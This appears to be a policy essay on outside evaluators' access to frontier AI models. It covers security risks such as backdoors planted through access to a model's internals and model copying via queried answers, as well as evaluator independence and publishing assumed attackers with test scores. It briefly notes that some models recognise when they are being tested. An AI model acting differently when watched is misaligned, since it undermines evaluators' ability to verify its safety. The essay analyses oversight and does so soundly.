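Deeper access to a company's models could help outsiders check its claims, but spies could exploit that access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

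They describe seven kinds of security risk and name state-sponsored groups among the main suspects for all except accidental exposure, where nobody intends harm. A state could steal an evaluator's password, keep using an account that should have expired, or copy the model's weights.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest, because an intruder could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Asking the model questions is among the safest, though an attacker who collected enough answers could use them to train a copy.

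The evidence is thin, as Hurel and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples come from outside AI evaluation. In the closest real case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network, but there was no sign that a foreign state was involved. Google supported the study, and a company in its position might welcome reasons to limit access. But Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and recommend controls such as secure computers, expiry dates and screening of evaluators' staff.

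Screening researchers could also narrow the range of threats tested. A researcher from Beijing would probably fail a check designed in Washington, and one from Nairobi might find it slow and costly to pass.

The study leaves out government evaluators, although an institute that receives a model early also lets its own state learn early what the model can do to other countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that an American executive order strengthens the US government's claim to see a model before anyone else. A foreign government could reasonably regard that early access as a security risk too.

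### Days instead of weeks

Even evaluators who get access may have little time to test. Some told Axios that they now have days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to have. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said deadlines are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side."

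An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation will probably avoid threats the company doesn't want to hear about, such as abuse by its own executives. Even without forbidding a test, the company can invite a different evaluator next time.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in getting more access, but its warning is plausible because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

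France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. This is sensible, but it favours people who have decisions to make, such as a ministry choosing a supplier. A villager whose clinic uses the model has no decision for the institute to inform, so somebody has to bring the villager's question to the institute.

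### Publishing the assumed attacker

The simplest remedy is to publish the threat model next to the score. Canada's institute wants every report to state the test's purpose and the kind of user it represents, such as a typical customer or a malicious one. It also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. To be useful, a disclosure by the US CAISI would have to cover more than ties to the developer under test, because the Commerce Secretary openly backs that developer's American rivals.

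The Kimi K3 assessment describes the simulated network and the settings of the American models. But it doesn't specify who the attacker is, so readers have to work out whether the scores apply to a criminal or a state.

A more ambitious proposal is to run one test under several groups' assumptions. A bank in Nairobi, a defence ministry and a civil liberties group could each name an attacker, the version of the model that attacker could get, and an unacceptable result. One successful break-in out of ten cheap attempts might alarm the bank. The ministry might want the test repeated with defenders on the network. The civil liberties group might ignore break-ins and ask whether the model would help an official search citizens' messages.

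No one seems to have published a trial of this for dangerous capabilities. The cost would depend on the test. UK AISI reported that one long run against the simulated network cost $85. At that rate, ten runs of each of four versions would cost $3,400, plus the work of building the versions. Repeating the $1.9 million laboratory trial for three kinds of attacker would cost about $5.7 million.

The burden on companies is a reasonable concern. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) discusses how regulators can get meaningful information about risk without demanding too much of developers. A separate trial for every worried group would clearly demand too much, but groups could share test runs where their assumptions overlap and add new ones only where a different attacker might change the result.

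A published threat model can also be wrong, but publishing it at least lets others find the mistakes. The EU code requires companies to model how each risk could lead to harm. Jan and Charbel (2025) argue that even the best current methods for doing this have severe flaws.

Security is a limited reason to keep threat models secret. Hurel and colleagues warn that a leaked threat model could help attackers choose targets, but rate evaluation data as a low risk for that kind of harm. Evaluators could name the type of attacker and still keep the detailed attack plan secret.

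Testing against several groups' assumptions would also produce several verdicts, and a company could advertise only the most favorable one. A government could invite only groups that share its fears. Companies could also skip consultation altogether under the EU code, which lists interviews with lay people and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a risk but lets companies choose the methods. A company could rely on web searches instead.
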